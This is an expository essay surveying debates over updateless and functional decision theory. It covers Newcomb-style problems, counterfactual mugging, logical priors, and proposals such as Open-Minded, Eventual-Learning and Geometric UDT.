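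Observation calibration and subjective-state calibration differ over calls that Omega makes only in his imagination. Suppose an agent would leave the small box if she saw that the large one was empty. Omega calls her procedure on "the large box is empty" in every run, yet in 99% of runs the large box ends up full. This is compatible with observation calibration, because whenever she really observes an empty box, it is empty. Subjective-state calibration requires her beliefs to reflect every run in which she has them, even those where she has them only in Omega's imagination. She should therefore believe only that the box *looks* empty, and be 99% confident that it is really full. Under subjective-state calibration, then, Omega may imagine only agents who know that they might be imaginary.

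With such beliefs, an agent can often choose well by her posterior, just as a causal decision theorist can take one box in Newcomb's problem if she thinks she may be the simulation. Demski therefore regards subjective-state calibration as the more favorable definition for supporters of updating. In Bomb, someone disposed to take Left has the experience of seeing a bomb in every run, because the predictor simulates the scene, but the bomb is real in only one run in a trillion trillion. Under this definition, her calibrated belief is that the bomb is almost certainly imaginary, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her. MacAskill's agent is certain that the bomb is real, which only observation calibration allows.

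Demski nevertheless leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. He can reinterpret essentially any problem calibrated for subjective states as one calibrated for observations. The reverse seems to require restrictions on what predictors may imagine, though he might change his mind about that. If we accept his preference and judge procedures by their average success, leaving the small box is better, and so is paying Omega. On those assumptions, an agent who asks about her act is not asking a separate question to which "take the $1,000" is the right answer.

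Some people won't accept that calibration matters. Demski quotes David Lewis, who thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Such a person might believe misleading statistics about smoking and want advice. Demski replies that a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose. That is a good reason for designers to require calibration, but Lewis was thinking of people who already exist.

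### What counts as a call

MacAskill questions whether predictions depend on an agent's procedure. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A predictor who knows only where the agent comes from can do better than chance without running anything like her algorithm. A follower of FDT will treat the link between her choice and the prediction as mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting that result. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to rest on how the predictor worked.

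He also imagines a physical process that causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the money. We could change this process in tiny steps into a full predictor that examines the agent and decides whether to reward her. At some step a follower of FDT has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, yet it is implausible that so small a change could matter so much. One could avoid this sudden switch by letting dependence come in degrees, like the matching probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma, but would still have to explain how to measure those degrees.

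MacAskill's deeper objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. A foreign calculator might be identical to ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "minus" in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it marks positive numbers there.

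Demski's definition avoids this difficulty in invented cases, because whoever states the problem specifies when the problem calls the decision procedure. The definition doesn't help someone work out whether a real colleague who predicts her is running part of her decision procedure. She has to know that before she can describe her situation as one of Demski's problems.

### Making bad outcomes impossible

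Demski's main inspiration was *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Soares's example, which has no predictor, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes someone's brain and makes her do the opposite of what she normally would, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. Someone tells the agent that she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has hit her.

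An evidential decision theorist calculates that taking the $100 would mean she had lost $900 overall, so she takes the $1, and the statement she heard turns out to be true. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100, because her choice can't bring about a cosmic ray. This makes the statement false, so nobody can put her in this problem as described. Soares regards this as a success because, he argues, the point of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible or at least very unlikely.

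Soares applies the same reasoning to predictors. If Omega never errs, an agent who would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one empty will never see it empty. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." Omega has to imagine the empty box to predict what she would do, and her choice in that imagined case prevents the box from being empty.

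This is persuasive with a perfect predictor, since the agent who loses $1,000 doesn't exist. But if the predictor errs 1% of the time, one in 100 agents who leave the small box goes home with nothing. MacAskill's agent also really does see a bomb. Soares says that such cases work just as well with 99% accuracy, but then the argument depends on the average over all the runs, including those where things went well, rather than on inconsistency.

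His correspondent objected at this point that FDT may be best in advance, but someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares recommended committing early to act as a follower of FDT. He also conceded that CDT is internally consistent, so no argument could persuade a true follower of CDT to drop it for problems that began in her past. He appealed instead to human beings, who have intuitions about good and bad choices before they adopt any theory and might give up CDT if its results seem bad enough.

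### Conflict within one agent

Demski gives another reason for judging an agent's decisions together, because otherwise she may not be a single agent. A heart pumps blood, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. What we call an agent is a large number of such fortunate coincidences serving shared purposes. Its parts don't usually work against each other, so good advice to an agent at one decision-point shouldn't frustrate her purposes at another. Taking the $1,000 on seeing an empty box frustrates her purposes in this way, because her readiness to take it is why she rarely sees a full box.

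Demski suggests *Pareto-optimality* as one way to make this exact, which requires that no other procedure be better by the preferences at some decision-points and worse by the preferences at none. But this test may not favour updateless choice. Suppose the agent at each decision-point judges a procedure only by what happens in the situation she knows she is in. Changing the response to a bomb from Left to Right then saves the agent who sees one and doesn't affect the agent who sees no bomb, since she still takes Left for free. On this reading, the updateless procedure fails the test. It passes only if the agent at each point also cares about how often she ends up at the others, which is much of what a critic denies.

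Demski allows for updating in some cases. An agent might want utility only in the real world. She then needs to know how Omega's coin landed to find out what she cares about, and she may refuse to pay without any conflict among her purposes. Demski isn't certain how the details work. Still, his concession makes the argument from unity weaker than the argument from average success, because it means a fully unified agent can refuse Omega.

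### Who does better, and where

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. He can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting whom he can blackmail, and nothing like this will happen again. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

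He also denies that followers of FDT generally do better. In *Procreation*, an agent knows that having children would make her miserable. But her father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice, and she would rather live miserably than not exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 50 to her, a life with children 10, and not existing 0. Suppose also that her father's choice had a 90% chance of matching whatever FDT recommends:

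- *If FDT recommended having children:* 0.9 × 10 = 9
- *If FDT recommended not having them:* 0.1 × 50 = 5

A follower of FDT therefore has children and gets 10. If she followed CDT, she would take her existence as settled, stay childless and get 50. Averaging over people who might never have been born doesn't help FDT here either, because as long as the father follows FDT, a daughter who follows CDT is just as likely to exist as one who follows FDT, and she lives better.

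The example works because a follower of FDT considers what would happen if FDT *in general* gave a certain answer, not just what would follow from her own disposition. A defender of FDT could call the example unfair, since the outcome depends on the father's decision as well as the daughter's. But Schwarz doubts that anyone has an independent definition of fairness on which FDT always does better. Causal decision theorists can also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because what they receive depends on a box whose contents they can't affect.

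Schwarz accepts that refusing blackmail and cooperating with one's twin can be useful traits, but offers another way to get them. If each twin faces five years in prison when both confess and one year when both stay silent, an agent who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will stay silent, even if she follows CDT. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Because these agents want something different from selfish ones, they don't show that a selfish agent should pay or confess. But they weaken the argument that evolution or a sensible designer would have to produce followers of FDT. They would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

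Demski's reply to the two-question view rests on average success, and Schwarz proposes a different measure. He would compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, *no matter how those problems came about*. The two measures give opposite results when the large box is empty:

| | Leave the small box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Demski: put the procedure in before Omega predicts | 990,990 | 11,000 |
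| Schwarz: start with the agent in front of an empty box | 0 | 1,000 |

Demski includes Omega's call to the procedure because he thinks it is part of the problem. Schwarz leaves it out because he thinks how an agent came to face a choice generally doesn't affect which choice is right. Each measures success in a way that assumes what the other wants him to prove. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better.

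MacAskill also objects to using the prior as the standard. Suppose he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his prior, avocado looks better, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski's answer is decisive here, because the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich MacAskill turns out to prefer. As in the case of the commuter's umbrella, the best policy agrees with updating, so the example has no bearing on Bomb, where the two conflict.

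### Planning and doing

The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends the *Single Choice Principle*, which creates difficulties for anyone who treats choosing a policy and choosing an act as separate questions. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* explains that the principle covers problems in which an agent has only one real choice to make. If it is rational for her to decide in advance to do X if she reaches a certain point, then X must be the rational thing to do when she gets there. The idea is that asking what to do if a claim is true is no different from learning that it is true and then asking what to do.

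Someone who says that Left is the best policy in Bomb and Right is the best act seems to violate this, because a policy includes what to do if one sees a bomb. She could reply that by "best policy" she means only that it would have been good to be a person whom the predictor expected to take Left. But then she is describing a useful trait and no longer telling the agent how to plan.

But the principle doesn't settle which box to take. A follower of UDT plans to take Left and takes it. A follower of CDT who plans after the predictor has died, but before looking in the boxes, can't affect the prediction. So she plans to take Right if she sees a bomb, and when she sees one, she takes Right. Her plan and her act differ only if she plans before the prediction, when a firm intention to take Left would have saved her $100.

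Resolute theorists, who hold that an agent should carry out her earlier plan even against her present preferences, reject the principle. In their view, she first evaluates a whole gamble, part of whose value lies in branches she will never reach, and later evaluates only one part of it, so her answers can differ without either being a mistake. Weatherson himself notes that violating the principle doesn't turn someone into a money pump or expose her to a sure loss, so he can't appeal to exploitation to rule out such violations.

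In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a closely related condition, on which an agent can rationally choose a plan if and only if she can rationally carry it out at each step. He found that an attractive form of CDT violates one direction of this condition, because an agent may rationally choose a plan that she can't rationally carry out. This can happen even if she has stable desires, updates by conditionalization, knows that she will choose rationally, and receives no relevant information between the choices. A causal decision theorist who argues against UDT by insisting that planning and doing must agree may therefore have to give up that form of her own theory.

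## The bet repeated every week: whether an updateless agent can learn

Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends the story of counterfactual mugging. After the coin lands tails and the agent pays her $100, Omega returns a week later and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. He says he will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000 every week that he predicted she would have paid on tails.

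A follower of UDT pays every time. Her answer in week 40 affects only what happens in week 40, and her prior still gives heads a probability of 0.5, so paying that week is still worth $4,950. Demski assumes she can afford the payments and values each dollar equally. She also discounts later weeks to keep the total finite, but this shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. After two years she has paid more than $10,000 and knows she will never get anything for it. If Omega had tossed a new coin each week, she would have won about half the time and almost certainly made a large profit.

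Someone who approved of paying once has no obvious reason to stop. One commenter on Demski's essay compared the case to a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another thought UDT's answer was fine. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, but he concedes that the case mainly persuades people who already half agree with him. The case is weak as an appeal to intuition but more useful as a test of whether knowing that the coin landed tails ever changes what the agent does.

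### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. Omega asks for money if the digit is 0 and would have paid if it were 1. When the digit is 0, the world in which Omega pays is logically impossible.

As in the one-shot version, a follower of UDT 1.0 stops paying once she has calculated the digit. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), cousin_it gives a reason for her to continue. Before calculating it, she thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. If she could rewrite her decision procedure then, she would make herself pay even if someone later showed her a proof that the digit is 0. UDT was meant to make such rewriting unnecessary, but here that would require her to keep using a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements even after the digit had become as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4.

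Nesov leaned towards refusing. An agent who sees tails learns where she is within a fixed collection of worlds, so she can go on ranking strategies as before. But if she calculates a digit, she changes her beliefs about the collection itself, and therefore about what each strategy is worth. He thought this violated UDT's assumptions.

It is also unclear what Omega would be predicting. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 post by Diffractor, supposes that Omega runs a copy of the agent and tampers with its arithmetic. Say the digit is really 1, so the prize is available, and Omega wants to know what the agent would do if it were 0. He has to alter every calculation from which the copy could learn the digit, and some of these may be disguised or include checks for tampering.

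Suppose two agents both plan to pay only if they can tell that the demand is imaginary. Omega alters all of one agent's calculations, so her copy concludes that the digit is 0, believes the demand is real, and refuses. He misses some of the other agent's calculations, so her copy still gets 1, realizes that it must be part of a prediction, and pays. Only the second agent wins the prize, although both follow the same rule. Diffractor concludes that the problem is unfair, because it rewards the way an agent thinks rather than what she decides. That is a good reason to give the version with pi less weight than the version with the coin, where nobody has to imagine different mathematics.

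### Mistakes that evidence can't outweigh

A Bayesian's prior may be badly wrong, but evidence usually corrects it. Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in a false theory, and each observation she makes is ten times as likely under the true theory. After three observations she is about evenly divided, and after six her confidence in the false theory has fallen to 0.1%. A follower of UDT who made the same observations would also bet against the false theory if the bet affected nothing else. But when her choice affects the worlds where that theory is true, she still gives those worlds a weight of 99.9%.

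Demski illustrates this with *Lizard World*. An agent's prior gives her an equal chance of living on Earth or in a world run by lizards, who admire updating and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is worth more than $4,950 to her, she refuses to pay Omega on Earth, even if she has lived there for decades and never seen a lizard. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what her world is like, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds like this.

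A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble, since one might start out convinced that a God who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. A sensible prior would presumably solve the problem for her, and for a follower of UDT too. Demski replied that an agent who updates has other remedies. Evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, and other people can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Neither changes the weight that the hypothesis has under UDT. Another commenter suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated how likely a UDT agent is to go wrong, but he didn't expect everything to cancel.

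Some updateless choices depend much less on the prior. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Demski, 2018) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate more than the predictor. If she decides to take one box without first working out his prediction, she gets the million in her actual situation. In the mugging, the gain goes to a possible self she no longer believes is real, and its size depends entirely on her prior. Doubts about priors are therefore a much more serious objection to paying Omega than to taking one box.

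### How early, and how ignorant of mathematics

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they don't agree on how early the agent's prior should be. The boldest answer is a prior from before the agent existed, in case someone studied her code before deciding whether to create her. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives an example in which a creator runs an agent only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to not existing. It can see why it should plant them only if it chooses as if it didn't yet know that it exists.

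Wyeth objects that an agent who goes back so far knows nothing about the universe except what she can work out by pure reason, so any fault in her prior will do far more damage. She could instead start from the time when she first knew the basic facts about her world. She couldn't make all her commitments at that time, because nobody can think through every possible commitment at once, so she would have to work some of them out later, from the earlier standpoint.

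She could use an early prior for coins and still rely on every theorem she knows, so whether she should also ignore mathematics she has since worked out is a separate question. In his 2017 post, Demski makes her ignorance of mathematics adjustable. He uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. She runs it briefly and uses the results to pick a policy, which determines how she uses what the inductor finds in a much longer run. She pays in the mugging with pi if the digit is too hard for the short run. A shorter first run makes her accept more bets of this kind but also take more mathematical nonsense seriously, and Demski has no principled way to choose its length.

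He mentions a bet on whether some large number is prime. Suppose the number has 100 digits, and Omega asks for $100 if it isn't prime but would have paid $10,000 if it were. Paying is the better policy if the prior probability that the number is prime is more than about 0.99%. The number isn't prime.

| What the agent takes into account | Probability of "prime" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| How common primes of this size are | 0.44% | Refuse |
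| Also that the number is odd | 0.87% | Refuse |
| Also that it isn't divisible by 3 | 1.3% | Pay |
| The result of a complete test | 0 | Refuse |

Each row describes a coherent standpoint, and UDT gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

### The use of knowing and the use of not reacting

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that a general rule exists. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that every piece of information brings the same trade-off. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help an agent in ways she can't foresee. But if her actions depend on that digit, she no longer coordinates with the version of herself who would have found a different one, and bets like Omega's require that coordination.

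Soto argues that she can't keep the strategic benefit by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision will itself depend on what she has learned. If it didn't, she would be ignoring the information after all. She could avoid this problem only by knowing in advance when each fact would matter. She might then resolve to use the digit in a television quiz and disregard it when she meets Omega.

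Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she can learn whatever she likes and react to it as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts that she can let her later acts depend on later information when this is good according to her prior, but he worries that her prior may be wrong about this. Yudkowsky's point removes any reason to fear information, but it doesn't help an agent who started with poor opinions about which information to act on.

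When an agent knows exactly how a predictor works, the trade-off sometimes has a definite solution. Diffractor describes a small mugging that depends on two bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent who would have handed over the dollar. The agent can look at the first bit before choosing.

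- *She ignores the first bit and always pays:* 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50
- *She pays only if the first bit is 1:* 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625

So she should look and react, provided that Omega keeps the first bit as it was when he works out what she would have done. If he instead always imagines her seeing a 0, he concludes that she would refuse and never gives her the prize. She still pays a dollar when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, so reacting loses her 12.5 cents on average.

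Diffractor concludes that an agent should first update on whatever the predictor keeps fixed and then choose her policy. In the weekly bet, Omega varies the coin, so by this rule she should keep paying. An agent who doesn't know what kinds of predictor she will meet needs a prior over predictors before she can follow the rule.

### Commitments from now on

Wyeth thinks the updateless theorists have taken a good idea too far. Bayesians ask that an agent's beliefs be consistent with one another, and that her later beliefs be consistent with her earlier ones and what she has learned. He finds this reasonable because people with sensible priors tend to agree in the end. Under UDT, an agent must be consistent with her earlier self, but she can't use evidence to correct that self's mistakes. If UDT is applied to mathematics too, he says, an agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because she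 was once wrong about a sum.

He suggests that she instead use everything she now knows to decide which commitments to make from here on. This is called "Son of EDT" on LessWrong, because it is what a follower of EDT would turn herself into if she could. Such an agent still does well in Newcomb's problem as long as she anticipated it.

In the weekly bet, the agent's behaviour depends on when she first thought about such games. If she considered them before Omega tossed the coin, she committed to paying, and she pays every week for ever. If she first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, she gains nothing by committing and refuses from the first week. Wyeth's proposal therefore gives up the benefits of bets she failed to foresee, which were the bets UDT handled better than resolute choice.

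It also brings back the old problem if she can rewrite herself from the moment of her creation, when she knows almost nothing. Wyeth accepts this but blames the situation more than the theory, since it is plainly unsafe to let an agent rewrite herself when she knows so little. He hopes an agent would have to learn a lot of mathematics before she saw any point in rewriting herself, and that by then she would do it sensibly.

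### Letting the prior change

Other proposals keep the updateless rule but allow the prior to change. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the term for theories that allow some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent who has failed to think of some possibility. When she becomes aware of it, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, with the new possibility included. She then switches to whichever policy still open to her is best by that prior. She is assigning probabilities to hypotheses that her old prior left out, so this isn't conditionalization.

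In their example, Alice plays Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. She loses 1 if she alone swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. He has predicted her policy and moves first. If he expects her never to swerve, he will swerve himself, so she plans to keep going whatever he does. Then he keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be the kind of driver who never swerves. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 1/2. Her plan to keep going is then worth −10 × 0.5 = −5, compared with −1 for swerving, so she swerves.

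A normal opponent can exploit this. If he foresees that his refusal to swerve will make her think of the reckless kind of driver, he will refuse, and she will lose 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and his colleagues also describe a version of their theory that ignores new possibilities whenever considering them would make the agent exploitable. They prefer the exploitable version because its policy is better according to Alice's improved prior.

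Open-mindedness doesn't change the result of the weekly bet. Once Omega has explained the game, the agent is aware of both heads and tails, and his later visits suggest no new hypothesis. Her revised prior for the coin is still 50–50, so she pays forever. If she has always been aware of Lizard World, she can reduce its weight only by changing her mind about how to set priors. In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the authors says that their original idea also allowed for such a change, but their post takes the method of setting priors as given and leaves logical uncertainty aside.

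In Demski's *Eventual Learning*, all evidence eventually enters the agent's prior. At time t, the agent follows UDT, using her fully updated beliefs from an earlier time f(t) as her prior. This earlier time can lag far behind t, as long as it grows without limit. Suppose that in week t she uses her beliefs from week t/10, rounded down. She learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, so this fact enters her prior in week 10. She pays for nine weeks, losing $900, and then refuses.

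If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she always chooses by beliefs she held before the latest toss, so she keeps paying. Eventual Learning therefore separates two cases that UDT treats alike, in the way many people would want. It also works for the digit of pi, if the lag applies to what she has proved.

In exchange, the agent gives up the policy that is best by her original prior. Over 100 weeks, ignoring discounting, always paying is worth $495,000 before the toss, while paying for nine weeks is worth $44,550. If she could rewrite herself before the toss, she would remove the lag and use the original prior permanently. An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay raises this objection, and Demski replies that nobody had proved that followers of UDT are content with their own procedure either. That reply is somewhat weaker now, because Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind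 in 2025 for several versions of UDT. His other reply, which still works, is that the agent wants to rewrite herself only because she trusts her prior, and a reason that comes from the prior isn't automatically a good one.

A variant called *Learning-UDT* restricts the prior instead of changing the rule. The agent must eventually act in a way that is best by both her original prior and every updated version of it. No agent can do this in the weekly bet, since the original prior always favours paying and the updated one always favours refusing. She would have to start with a prior that effectively excludes such bets. Demski's opponent replies that such bets may exist, and that someone who assumes otherwise without evidence is deluded.

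### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 essay also sketches a way to pay Omega a limited number of times. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. Demski treats the heads world and the tails world as two parties who get nothing if they fail to agree. He then applies John Nash's bargaining rule, which here maximizes the product of what each party ends up with.

| Times she pays | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
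|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

She pays twice. But in the tails world she has no reason to accept this bargain, because she could keep her $500 by refusing, and she can get nothing from the heads world in return.

In November 2025 Demski turned the sketch into a definite proposal, *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses. If they can't agree, she does what an agent who updates would do. Among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than this fallback, she chooses the one that maximizes the product, over all hypotheses H, of

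EU(policy | H) − EU(fallback | H).

The result is Pareto-optimal across the hypotheses.

He designed it for a machine that has to learn what people value. Suppose they value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the machine will find out which within seconds. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If only the actual world matters, the best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average. But they may also care about what the machine would have made if their values had been different. If they care about both worlds equally, the figures are:

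| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A machine that follows UDT makes rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies. One that follows Geometric UDT has the fallback of making what people value. It keeps to this fallback because always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. It behaves as if it had given rainbows a weight of about 0.47 instead of 0.5. Demski calls such weights the "fair" prior, to distinguish them from the "honest" prior, which expresses the agent's beliefs.

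A commenter thought UDT's original answer was right. The commenter argued that if people care equally about both worlds whatever their values are, it doesn't matter which world they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that the 50% expresses uncertainty about what people truly value, and that he wants a guarantee for those values, whichever they are. That is reasonable to want, but pursuing it no longer maximizes expected utility under the honest prior.

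Under Geometric UDT, whether the agent pays in the weekly bet depends on how she divides up her prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, and paying even once leaves her $100 worse off under tails. She therefore refuses from the first visit, and would also refuse in the original mugging. She would pay only if she got something in return in the tails world, for example from a second predictor who offered the reverse bet. If heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis, only their average counts, and she pays every week. Geometric UDT includes no rule for dividing up the prior, so the question of which facts to ignore remains, now as a question about how to divide the prior.

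It also breaks down when two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Neither can gain, and the product is always zero, however much the remaining hypotheses would benefit. Demski expects this to be common with broad priors and machine learning. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes human values.

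### What makes a prior good

All of these repairs depend on some view about which parts of a prior should last. Demski's 2024 essay considers a machine that has the right utility function but still needs a prior. Its designers want to give it the human prior and have narrowed this down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the machine will be able to. If acting on the wrong candidate would be a disaster by the standards of the right one, the designers will want the machine to identify and drop the wrong one rather than keep choosing by an equal mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse and have reason not to bind themselves to their present guess.

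This is a problem for the first two strengths of the priority claim, which put policies before updated probabilities but rank the policies by a prior. The commuter with the umbrella can start with a poor estimate of how often it rains, because a few months of weather will correct it. A follower of UDT cannot rely on evidence to correct her prior when her choice affects what happens in worlds that evidence has ruled out. She therefore depends on her prior more than an ordinary Bayesian does, and has a greater need for an account of what makes a prior good. The usual candidates, such as favouring simple hypotheses or treating similar ones alike, are standards for what to believe before seeing the evidence, so she has to answer a question about belief before she can say which policy is best.

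Someone who reads the weights as degrees of caring can reply that no prior is mistaken, and that an agent who pays every week still cares about the heads world. But then an agent who refuses Omega for the sake of imaginary lizards isn't making a mistake either.
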